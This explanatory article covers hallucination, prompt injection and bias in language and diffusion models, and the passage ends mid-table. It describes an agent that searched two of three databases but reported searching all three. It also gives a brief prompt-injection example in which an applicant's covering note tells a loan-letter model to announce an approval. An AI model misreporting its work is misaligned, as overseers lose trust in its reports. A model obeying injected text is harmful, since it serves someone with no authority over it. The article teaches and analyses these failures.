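# Hallucination, prompt injection and bias in large language models and diffusion models

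## How classifiers and generative models work, and what failure means for each

Machine-learning systems fall roughly into two classes, those that predict and those that generate. A *classifier* is a predictive system that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". A *generative model* produces new text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. The US standards agency NIST divided its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI the same way, and noted that predictive systems still dominated industrial use. The two best-known families of generative model are *large language models* (LLMs), which write text, and *diffusion models*, which mostly make images. Both can fail through *hallucination*, in which the output is false or impossible; *prompt injection*, in which the model follows an instruction from someone with no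 authority to give it; and *bias*, in which the outputs systematically favour some groups, views or styles.

Suppose a bank runs two systems. One is a classifier that takes in a loan application and returns "approve" or "refuse". The other is an LLM that uses the decision and the applicant's file to write a letter explaining the decision. If the classifier fails, an applicant is wrongly approved or refused. If the LLM fails, the letter might give an invented reason, or the right reason in a tone that the LLM uses mainly for customers with foreign names.

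### The classifier that decides

The bank's past loans are the training data. For each past customer, the bank has a row of *features* (income, existing debts, years in the same job) and a label recording whether the customer repaid. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit its outputs to those labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model then computes a score for each label. With two labels, a single score $R$ is enough, and the bank approves the applicant if $R > t$, where $t$ is the *threshold*. The bank chooses $t$, and a higher threshold turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, study credit decisions in this form, using the American FICO credit score as their case.

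Most predictive models learn only the boundary between labels, which is why NIST calls them discriminative. The loan model, for example, could not produce a typical application.

A wrong label is a *misclassification*. The loan model can misclassify by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid, and anyone with a set of past cases and their outcomes can count both kinds of error. A frequent cause is *distribution shift*, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A model trained on data from years of low interest rates may score applicants badly once rates rise, because the same income and debts now go with more defaults. Each application can still look normal. Distribution shift also affects generative models, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes good performance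 under such shifts in what it means for an LLM or an image generator to be reliable.

Attackers cause other errors deliberately. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that it stays close to the original but receives the label the attacker wants. NIST lists cases in which doctored images have led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. A loan applicant who discovered that splitting one debt into two raised the score could exploit the model in much the same way. These attacks take advantage of the arithmetic that connects features to scores, rather than giving the classifier instructions.

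### Unequal errors, and two definitions of fairness

A classifier can also do well on average and badly for one group of people. Removing group membership from the data is not enough to prevent this because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, the model can often reconstruct it from other features, such as an address. So researchers compare the classifier's decisions across groups, which they can do in several ways.

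Write $A$ for an applicant's group, $Y$ for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision (1 for approval). *Demographic parity*, in the notation of *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020), requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

*Equalised odds*, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the comparison separately among people with the same true outcome:

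$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$, this equates the *true positive rates*, the share of good borrowers in each group who get a loan. For $y=0$, it equates the *false positive rates*, the share of future defaulters in each group who get one. The two definitions can conflict sharply. The following example compares three ways of deciding who gets a loan in two groups of 100 applicants each, where 50 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1 would repay.

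| Way of deciding | Group | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold | 0 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |
| | 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32% |
| Score for group 0, coin toss for group 1 | 0 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |
| | 1 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 50% |
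| Perfect foresight | 0 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 50% |
| | 1 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20% |

Score and threshold satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. The coin toss violates equalised odds but satisfies demographic parity, even though good borrowers in group 1 fare much worse under it than those in group 0. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly for this reason, since a lender can pick carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass. They also object that a lender who foresaw every default and approved exactly the people who would repay would fail the test, only because the groups repay at different rates, as the last two rows show.

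The same paper describes two limits of equalised odds. First, it can conflict with calibration, the property that a score matches observed frequencies (about 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 repay). A score that is calibrated within each group will not in general satisfy equalised odds. Second, the criterion uses only outcomes, decisions and group membership. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary worlds in which those statistics are identical. In one, the best score uses the applicant's group directly. In the other, it uses only the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and drives repayment. No test based only on those statistics can distinguish the two worlds, though many people would call the first score discriminatory and hesitate to say the same of the second. The paper also defines a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive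 rates.

### The usual repairs

Engineers have standard remedies for these failures. They collect more labelled data, especially from the groups or conditions in which the model errs most. They move the threshold when one kind of error does more harm than the other. They recalibrate the model, rescaling its scores so that a score of 0.8 again corresponds to an 80% chance of repayment. They add a *reject option*, under which the classifier does not label applications that score too near the threshold and passes them to a human loan officer. They use adversarial training to defend against attackers, adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. They also impose fairness constraints, which require the classifier to meet a criterion such as equalised odds.

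*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* sorts the methods for imposing such a constraint into changes to the data before training, extra penalties during training and adjustments to the decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues adjust the decisions by giving each group its own threshold. Where one threshold per group cannot equalise both error rates, they set two for a group and decide the cases that fall between them at random. This leaves the trained model unchanged but lowers accuracy, because the adjusted classifier can do no better than the scores allow for the group they predict worst. Defences against attack have less theoretical support. According to NIST, engineers mostly adopt them because they appear to work, without a proof that they will hold against the next technique.

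### The language model that writes the letter

An LLM handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Suppose the letter has reached "We are unable to approve your". The model might give "application" a probability of 0.6, "loan" 0.2 and "request" 0.15, and spread the remaining 0.05 over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write the probability of a whole text $x$ of $D$ tokens as a product of these steps:

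$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is in effect a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. The product behaves differently from any one factor because each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) note in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that a left-to-right model never revises a token, so an early mistake stays in the text and influences what follows. The model can correct the mistake only by adding text later.

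The probabilities come from *pretraining*, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already there to serve as the correct answer. Pretraining maximises the average of $\log p(x)$ over the training texts, and Lai and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between the distribution of the data and that of the model. The divergence is asymmetric in how it penalises errors. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, while probability placed on text that no one would write raises it only indirectly, by leaving less for the rest.

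A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably do what someone asks. *Post-training* makes it follow requests more reliably. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. With human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. For the bank's letters, people might prefer the draft that sounds more considerate.

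A deployed model's input contains more than the user's question. The company that deploys the model usually puts a *system prompt* first, such as an instruction to write courteously and give the main reason for each decision. Documents may follow. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages in a database and adds them to the input. Many LLMs can also use *tools*. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the input as more tokens. NIST gives web browsing and command-line use as examples. A model that acts through tools is an *agent*. The bank's letter-writing LLM would be an agent if the bank let it look up the applicant's account and email the finished letter.

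### The diffusion model that draws the picture

The bank might also want a picture of a loan officer for its website. A diffusion model makes one by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To train it, engineers run the process the other way and spoil real images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that showed the method could produce high-quality images, give the spoiled image in a single formula:

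$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image as a list of pixel values, and $x_t$ is the same image after $t$ steps of noising. The noise $\epsilon$ is an equally long list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the image remains. It equals $(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$, where $\beta_s$ is the variance of the noise that step $s$ adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised $\beta$ evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, the weight on the image, $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$, is almost 1 after the first step, about 0.28 after 500 steps and about 0.006 at the end, when $x_t$ is almost entirely noise.

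During training, the computer repeatedly picks an image, a step number $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$, and combines them using the formula to produce a noisy image $x_t$. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and is trained to minimise the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$.

A network that can estimate the noise has also learned the *score function*, which has nothing to do with the credit score $R$. The score function is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, or in plainer words the direction in which a noisy sample should move to become more probable. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, state the link:

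$$s_\theta(x_t, t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

The minus sign is there because the noise pushed the image away from the region where real images lie, so moving back means going in the opposite direction.

To generate a picture, the model starts at $x_T$, which is pure noise, and repeats this update until it arrives at $x_0$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

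Here $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$. The bracketed expression subtracts part of the estimated noise, and the last term adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$, except at the final step. Small steps matter because many clean images could lie behind one very noisy image, and Lai and colleagues note that the best possible estimate at that point is a blurry average of them. The early steps therefore settle the overall layout, and the later steps settle the detail. Running a network 1,000 times is slow, so newer samplers skip steps.

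None of this yet makes the picture show a loan officer. For that the network also receives the text prompt $c$ as an input when it estimates the noise. Practical systems, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes them, often do the whole computation on a compressed version of the image, which saves time, and they strengthen the pull of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training the computer leaves the prompt out now and then, typically one time in ten, so that a single network learns the score both with a prompt and without one ($\varnothing$). During generation it combines the two:

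$$s_{\text{guided}} = s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\,s_\theta(x_t,t,c) - s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big]$$

With $\omega = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\omega = 1$ the network uses its prompted estimate unchanged. Values above 1 overshoot that estimate in the direction of the prompt. The pictures then match the prompt more closely and, as Lai and colleagues observe, usually vary less.

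A *diffusion language model* applies diffusion to text. It starts from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and fills in or revises many positions at once, over several rounds. By October 2026, Inception, Google and NVIDIA had released such models, though Kuleshov and colleagues report that no one had yet trained one at the scale of the leading left-to-right LLMs.

### What changes when the output is a letter or a picture

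The bank defined the loan classifier's two possible outputs before training. A 200-token letter drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{1000}$ possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody can list all the meaningful ones. A bank can ask an LLM to reply with the single word "approve" or "refuse", and NIST mentions that people use generative models for predictive tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Even then, other tokens still have some probability unless software blocks them.

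There is also no single right letter. Two drafts could share hardly a sentence and both be accurate and polite. A draft can also be only partly wrong. It might give the correct decision and telephone number but include a reason that appears nowhere in the file. With images, correctness can depend on the whole set of outputs. One image of a male loan officer is an acceptable answer to the prompt, but a hundred images, all of men, may not be.

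A trained classifier gives the same application the same decision every time, unless it uses the randomised thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. An LLM that samples its tokens will write a different letter if given the same file again, and a diffusion model that starts from different noise will draw a different officer. An operator can remove the LLM's deliberate randomness by making it take the most probable token at every step. Otherwise, a fault may appear only some of the time. For example, an LLM may write nineteen sound letters from the same file and invent a reason in the twentieth.

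The inputs also differ. The loan classifier receives numbers and categories in named columns, so if an applicant types "approve this application" into the box for the employer's name, the classifier processes it only as an employer's name. The LLM receives the system prompt, the decision and the applicant's covering note as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that the model has no inherent separation between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. A sentence in the covering note that tells the model to announce an approval therefore arrives in the same form as the bank's instructions.

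## What counts as a hallucination in text, and how it is measured

In text, a *hallucination* is content that a model presents as sound but that is false or lacks support in the source the model had to work from. Suppose the bank's LLM writes that the bank refused a loan because of a missed credit-card payment, but the applicant's file mentions no missed payment. This claim is a hallucination even if the applicant did miss a payment, because the file doesn't support it. Yang and colleagues describe hallucination more narrowly, as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence, which would include the claim only if it were false. A bank would want to catch the claim even if it happened to be true, because the next invented claim will probably be false.

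The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case in which two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline and filed a brief citing at least six judicial decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records ten items of invented case law in the filing, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Misrepresentations are the hardest to catch. Searching for a case by name exposes an invented one, but as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, a real case that does not support the lawyer's claim passes that search, so somebody has to read it.

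### The source and the world

A statement can fail against the source or against the world. Researchers call agreement with a supplied source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, also divided unfaithful statements in two. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out, and it can be true. Here is how four sentences from the bank's letters would come out:

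| Sentence in the letter | What the file records | What is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are £21,000." | £12,000 | £12,000 | Intrinsic and false |
| "You missed a payment in March." | Nothing about payments | No missed payment | Extrinsic and false |
| "You missed a payment in March." | Nothing about payments | A missed payment in March | Extrinsic and true |
| "Your income is £30,000." | £30,000 | £35,000 | Faithful and false |

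Few people would call the last sentence a hallucination. The model did its job and the bank should correct its file.

The terms become ambiguous when no source is supplied, as when a user simply asks a question. Some researchers then treat the training data as the source, so an extrinsic hallucination is one the training data do not support. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers seldom publish their training data. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead compares answers with authoritative publications, so it tests factuality.

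### Lies, slips, old facts and fiction

False sentences have several other sources, including lying. A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another in order to deceive. The sentence about the missed payment could in principle be a lie, and nobody could tell from the letter alone. Better evidence of lying would be that the model gives the right answer whenever it has nothing to gain from the wrong one. A model that lacks a fact cannot lie about it, and that seems to be usually the case with obscure facts.

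In a reasoning slip, the model starts from correct facts but makes a mistake in working from them. If the letter gives the right debts (£12,000) and the right income (£30,000) but puts the ratio at 45% instead of 40%, the mistake is in the division, and a calculator would fix it but better recall of facts would not. Many tests score only the final answer, so they count slips and hallucinations together. They also tend to mark outdated facts as wrong. A model that quotes last year's interest rate learned a fact that used to be true, and it needs newer data.

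Fiction that a user requests is not a hallucination, because nobody presents it as fact. But Charlotin's database includes a Brazilian case from 2023 in which a lawyer supported a petition to the electoral court with a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The court fined the lawyer for bad-faith litigation. The case belongs in a record of AI misuse in court, though the model may have done what the lawyer asked.

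Other cases put more strain on the definition:

- **A correct guess.** Ask a model for the birthday of an obscure official and it may produce a more or less random date, which will be right about once in 365 tries. By the definition above, the lucky date is no hallucination, and every test that compares answers with a key will give credit for it. Repeating the question would expose the guess, since the date would keep changing.
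- **A true claim that the source does not support.** Whether this matters depends on the job. In a summary of a loan file it is an error. In a general explanation of how loans work, the user probably wants the model to draw on what it learned in training.
- **A question with a false premise.** A customer asks why the bank raised its fee in May, when the bank did no such thing. If the model supplies a reason, it hallucinates, even though the customer introduced the falsehood. It should have rejected the premise. Short factual benchmarks mostly miss this failure, because their authors pick questions that have one true answer.
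- **An agent that reports work it did not do.** An agent has to search three databases, searches two, and reports that it searched all three. The log of its actions serves as the source, and the report contradicts it, so the hallucination is intrinsic. It is also the case in which a charge of lying is most plausible, because the log was usually part of the model's input when it wrote the report.

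### Four kinds of test

The simplest test asks short factual questions and allows no tools, so the model must answer from what it learned in training. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and have a single short answer each. An LLM compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google DeepMind later removed duplicates and faulty reference answers and cut the set to 1,000 questions, called SimpleQA Verified.

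A faithfulness test gives a model a document and checks whether its response stays within it. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), three LLMs from different companies first judge whether a response addresses the request, then whether the document supports it. The first check is needed because an evasive response can still be faithful. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar test called MLCR-AA on long medical records. An answer passes only if at least two of three LLM judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. This rule catches intrinsic hallucinations but could miss extrinsic ones.

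Long answers need another approach, because a page of text can contain forty true claims and two false ones. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had an LLM split biographies into single facts and check each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in biographies that ChatGPT wrote at the time. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, describes the same two steps in *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations*, but its models check each claim against the documents for the legal task.

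Claim-by-claim checking has two weaknesses. A model can score well by writing three safe sentences, because the score is based only on the claims it made, not on what it left out. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error in how they are connected. "The bank refused your loan because your income fell" contains two facts, that the bank refused the loan and that the income fell. Both can be true even if the bank refused the loan for another reason.

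The newest tests check the finished work of agents. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis developed with Harvey, has 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, an agent reads the documents of a legal matter and writes a work product such as a memo or a deposition summary. Three LLMs grade the work against 44 to 90 criteria per task. In a separate check for hallucinations, one LLM judge lists suspect statements and quotes its evidence. A second judge compares each item with the documents, upholds, dismisses or merges it, and rates those that remain as material or minor. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero.

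The check counts statements that contradict the documents, content the agent wrongly attributes to them, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in them. The agent can therefore use general legal knowledge but cannot make up facts about the client. The check does not cover citations to case law and statutes, so it would not penalise the invented decisions in *Mata*.

Three systems share the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reports, 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or three or four across all 120 tasks. Two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are from OpenAI. The checker, GPT-6 Sol, is also from OpenAI, so the result calls for some caution. Artificial Analysis found very little favouritism among the three judges that grade the criteria, but the hallucination check has no panel of rival models to average out any favouritism. The count also leaves out runs that the agent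 abandoned or did not finish.

LLMs do nearly all the grading in these tests, and a grader can detect only the errors it has the material to check. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark of office work, the judge that applies the criteria sees the agent's finished files but not the sources they cite. It is instructed to assess whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, so a reference to a page that does not exist could pass. A high score on a benchmark of professional work is therefore weak evidence that the work is free of hallucinations, unless the grader had the sources.

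### AA-Omniscience in detail

AA-Omniscience is the short-question test with the most useful current results, because it measures what a model knows separately from how it responds when it does not know the answer. In the original version, which Jackson and colleagues describe, an automated agent writes questions from authoritative publications and then rewrites or discards the vague ones. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard.

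The model under test has no documents or tools. It is prompted to answer only if it is confident, and to treat abstaining as better than a wrong answer. Another LLM then assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that admits not knowing the exact value counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. The current version uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead.

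Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. The benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions.

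On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, which is about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The lowest rate on the leaderboard is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

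Fable 5.2 gets 12 of every 91 questions wrong, or about 13%, counting only those to which it gives a fully right or fully wrong answer. The 57% covers only the questions it failed to get right, which are the hardest ones for a model this knowledgeable, so it does not mean that most of what the model says is false.

The leaderboard figures also imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Its accuracy can be no higher than about 66%, because it gives so few wrong answers and is still not among the top three on net score, where third place has 64. Fable 5.2 therefore answers more questions correctly but also gives more wrong answers, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

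The hallucination rate has odd properties at the extremes, as a comparison of Fable 5.2 with three imaginary models makes clear:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Knows almost everything, never abstains | 95% | 5% | 0% | 90 | 100% |
| Knows little, usually abstains | 5% | 8% | 87% | −3 | 8% |
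| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The cautious model in the third row is imaginary, but the third-lowest hallucination rate on the real leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. A model of that size can store far fewer facts than a leading one, but it can still get a low rate by declining to answer. Abstaining can also improve the net score. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth on that measure among the 36 they tested. None did so, and even the most reluctant attempted 42% of the questions.

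Models already ranked differently on the three measures when the benchmark came out. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its high setting) both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. By the formulas above, Grok 4 has a net score of about 0 and GPT-5 about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so its net score was also below zero. Artificial Analysis concluded in its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that high knowledge does not guarantee low hallucination.

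Any single score also depends on how heavily it penalises a wrong answer. The net score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Someone looking up the dose of a drug would want a heavier penalty. With a penalty of $k$ points, Fable 5.2 would score $79-12k$, so a model that always abstains, and therefore scores zero, would beat it once $k$ passes about 6.6. Fable 5.2 might well abstain more often if its prompt mentioned such a penalty, so this result reflects the scoring more than the model.

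Models have improved a lot, though nobody can say exactly how much. The best net score in November 2025 was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the best now is 67. The two scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The change lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 in April 2026, so scores had already risen on the old questions.

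### Court cases

Benchmarks use questions that people chose for their difficulty. Charlotin's database is the longest record of errors that reached real readers. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, except for some cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which Charlotin admits are a judgement call. Other trackers use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom, and reached 100 in October.

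The count has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. By 17 May 2026 it was 1,455. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 2,334 as of 23 November. Charlotin thinks this is not very many, "all things considered".

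He may be right, but the database cannot confirm or refute his claim. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the 2,334 cases cannot be converted into a rate. The count also omits false citations that lawyers caught before filing, that no one noticed, or that judges noticed but did not address. It depends on how often models hallucinate, how many people use them for legal work, how carefully those people check the output, and how alert the courts are.

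The same problem arises in deciding who or what is to blame. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases from the database in which lawyers were responsible, up to October 2025. About 90% of the law firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small firms may check less, or they may make up most of the profession and have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake before filing. Only 34 of the cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, which may mostly reflect its popularity. Six involved tools from the legal publisher Westlaw, one of the companies whose specialised products Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested in *Hallucination-Free?*. Pfefferkorn also found 160 American cases in which people represented themselves, more than the 114 involving lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against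 Real Court Records*, reports that such people still account for most of the database.

The quarterly figures for 2026 seem more encouraging. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. AI use among lawyers does not seem to have fallen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, either the error rate per filing must have dropped or the errors have become harder to spot.

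The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since found about 230 older cases, an increase of about a third. A similar increase in the figure for the third quarter of 2026 would lift it above the current figure for the first quarter, although the first-quarter figure may also grow.

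The types of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A fake quotation from a real case takes longer to find than a fake case, so it is less likely to reach the database.

### News and medical answers

Studies that have experts read every answer in a sample avoid the problem of a missing denominator. The largest for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and assessed about 3,000 responses. They found at least one significant problem in 45%. That figure covers much more than hallucination, though it has often been used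 as a hallucination rate. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and these included outdated information as well as invented details, so the share of responses with a hallucination in the strict sense was probably below 20% for these mid-2025 consumer products. The assistants could search the web, so the study tested how they handled sources at least as much as what they had learned in training.

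In medicine, the hallucination rate depends heavily on the task. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), an LLM wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations. Clinicians compared 12,999 sentences of the notes with the transcripts and judged 1.47% to be hallucinations. They rated 44% of those as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. This rate is per sentence, whereas the rate in the news study was per response. If errors fell independently at this rate, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share of affected notes is probably lower, but it would still be many times 1.47%.

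*Multi-Model Assurance Analysis Showing Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks during Clinical Decision Support* (Omar et al., 2025) tested how six LLMs respond to false premises, using 300 short case descriptions that each contained one invented detail, such as a fictitious laboratory test or disease. The LLMs repeated the detail or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their responses, depending on the model. Real patients' notes rarely contain fictitious diseases, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a doctor would meet the problem. But they suggest that a model can summarise a consultation almost faultlessly and still build on an error that someone else put into the record. Developers have since replaced the models in both medical studies, so new tests are needed to find out whether the results hold for the systems of late 2026.

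## Why language models hallucinate

When a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, the cause of the hallucination is obvious. Hallucinations that nobody ever wrote down are harder to explain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

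In their explanation, pretraining produces a model that will state some falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers judge their models mostly by tests that reward guessing.

### Generating statements and checking them

The first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument compares generating a true statement with checking whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be turned into a checker, because it assigns a probability to every text. The checker accepts every statement whose probability is above a chosen cut-off and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this checker makes many mistakes, a model that fits its training data well must also generate many errors.

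Suppose there are 1,000 people, and every sentence anyone writes gives one person's birthday. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 possible true sentences and 364,000 false ones. The training text is entirely true but covers only 800 of the people. After training, the model always gives the right date for those 800. It has no information about the other 200, so it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of them.

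| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{V}$ | Valid statements | 1,000 true birthdays |
| $\mathcal{E}$ | Plausible errors | 364,000 false birthdays |
| $p$ | The distribution from which the training text comes, which contains no errors | 0.001 for each true birthday |
| $\hat{p}$ | The distribution the model learned | 0.001 for each of 800 true birthdays, and 0.2 spread over the 73,000 possible sentences about the other 200 people |
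| $\text{err}$ | The probability that the model generates an error, $\hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$ | 19.9% |
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | The classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?") | 10% |
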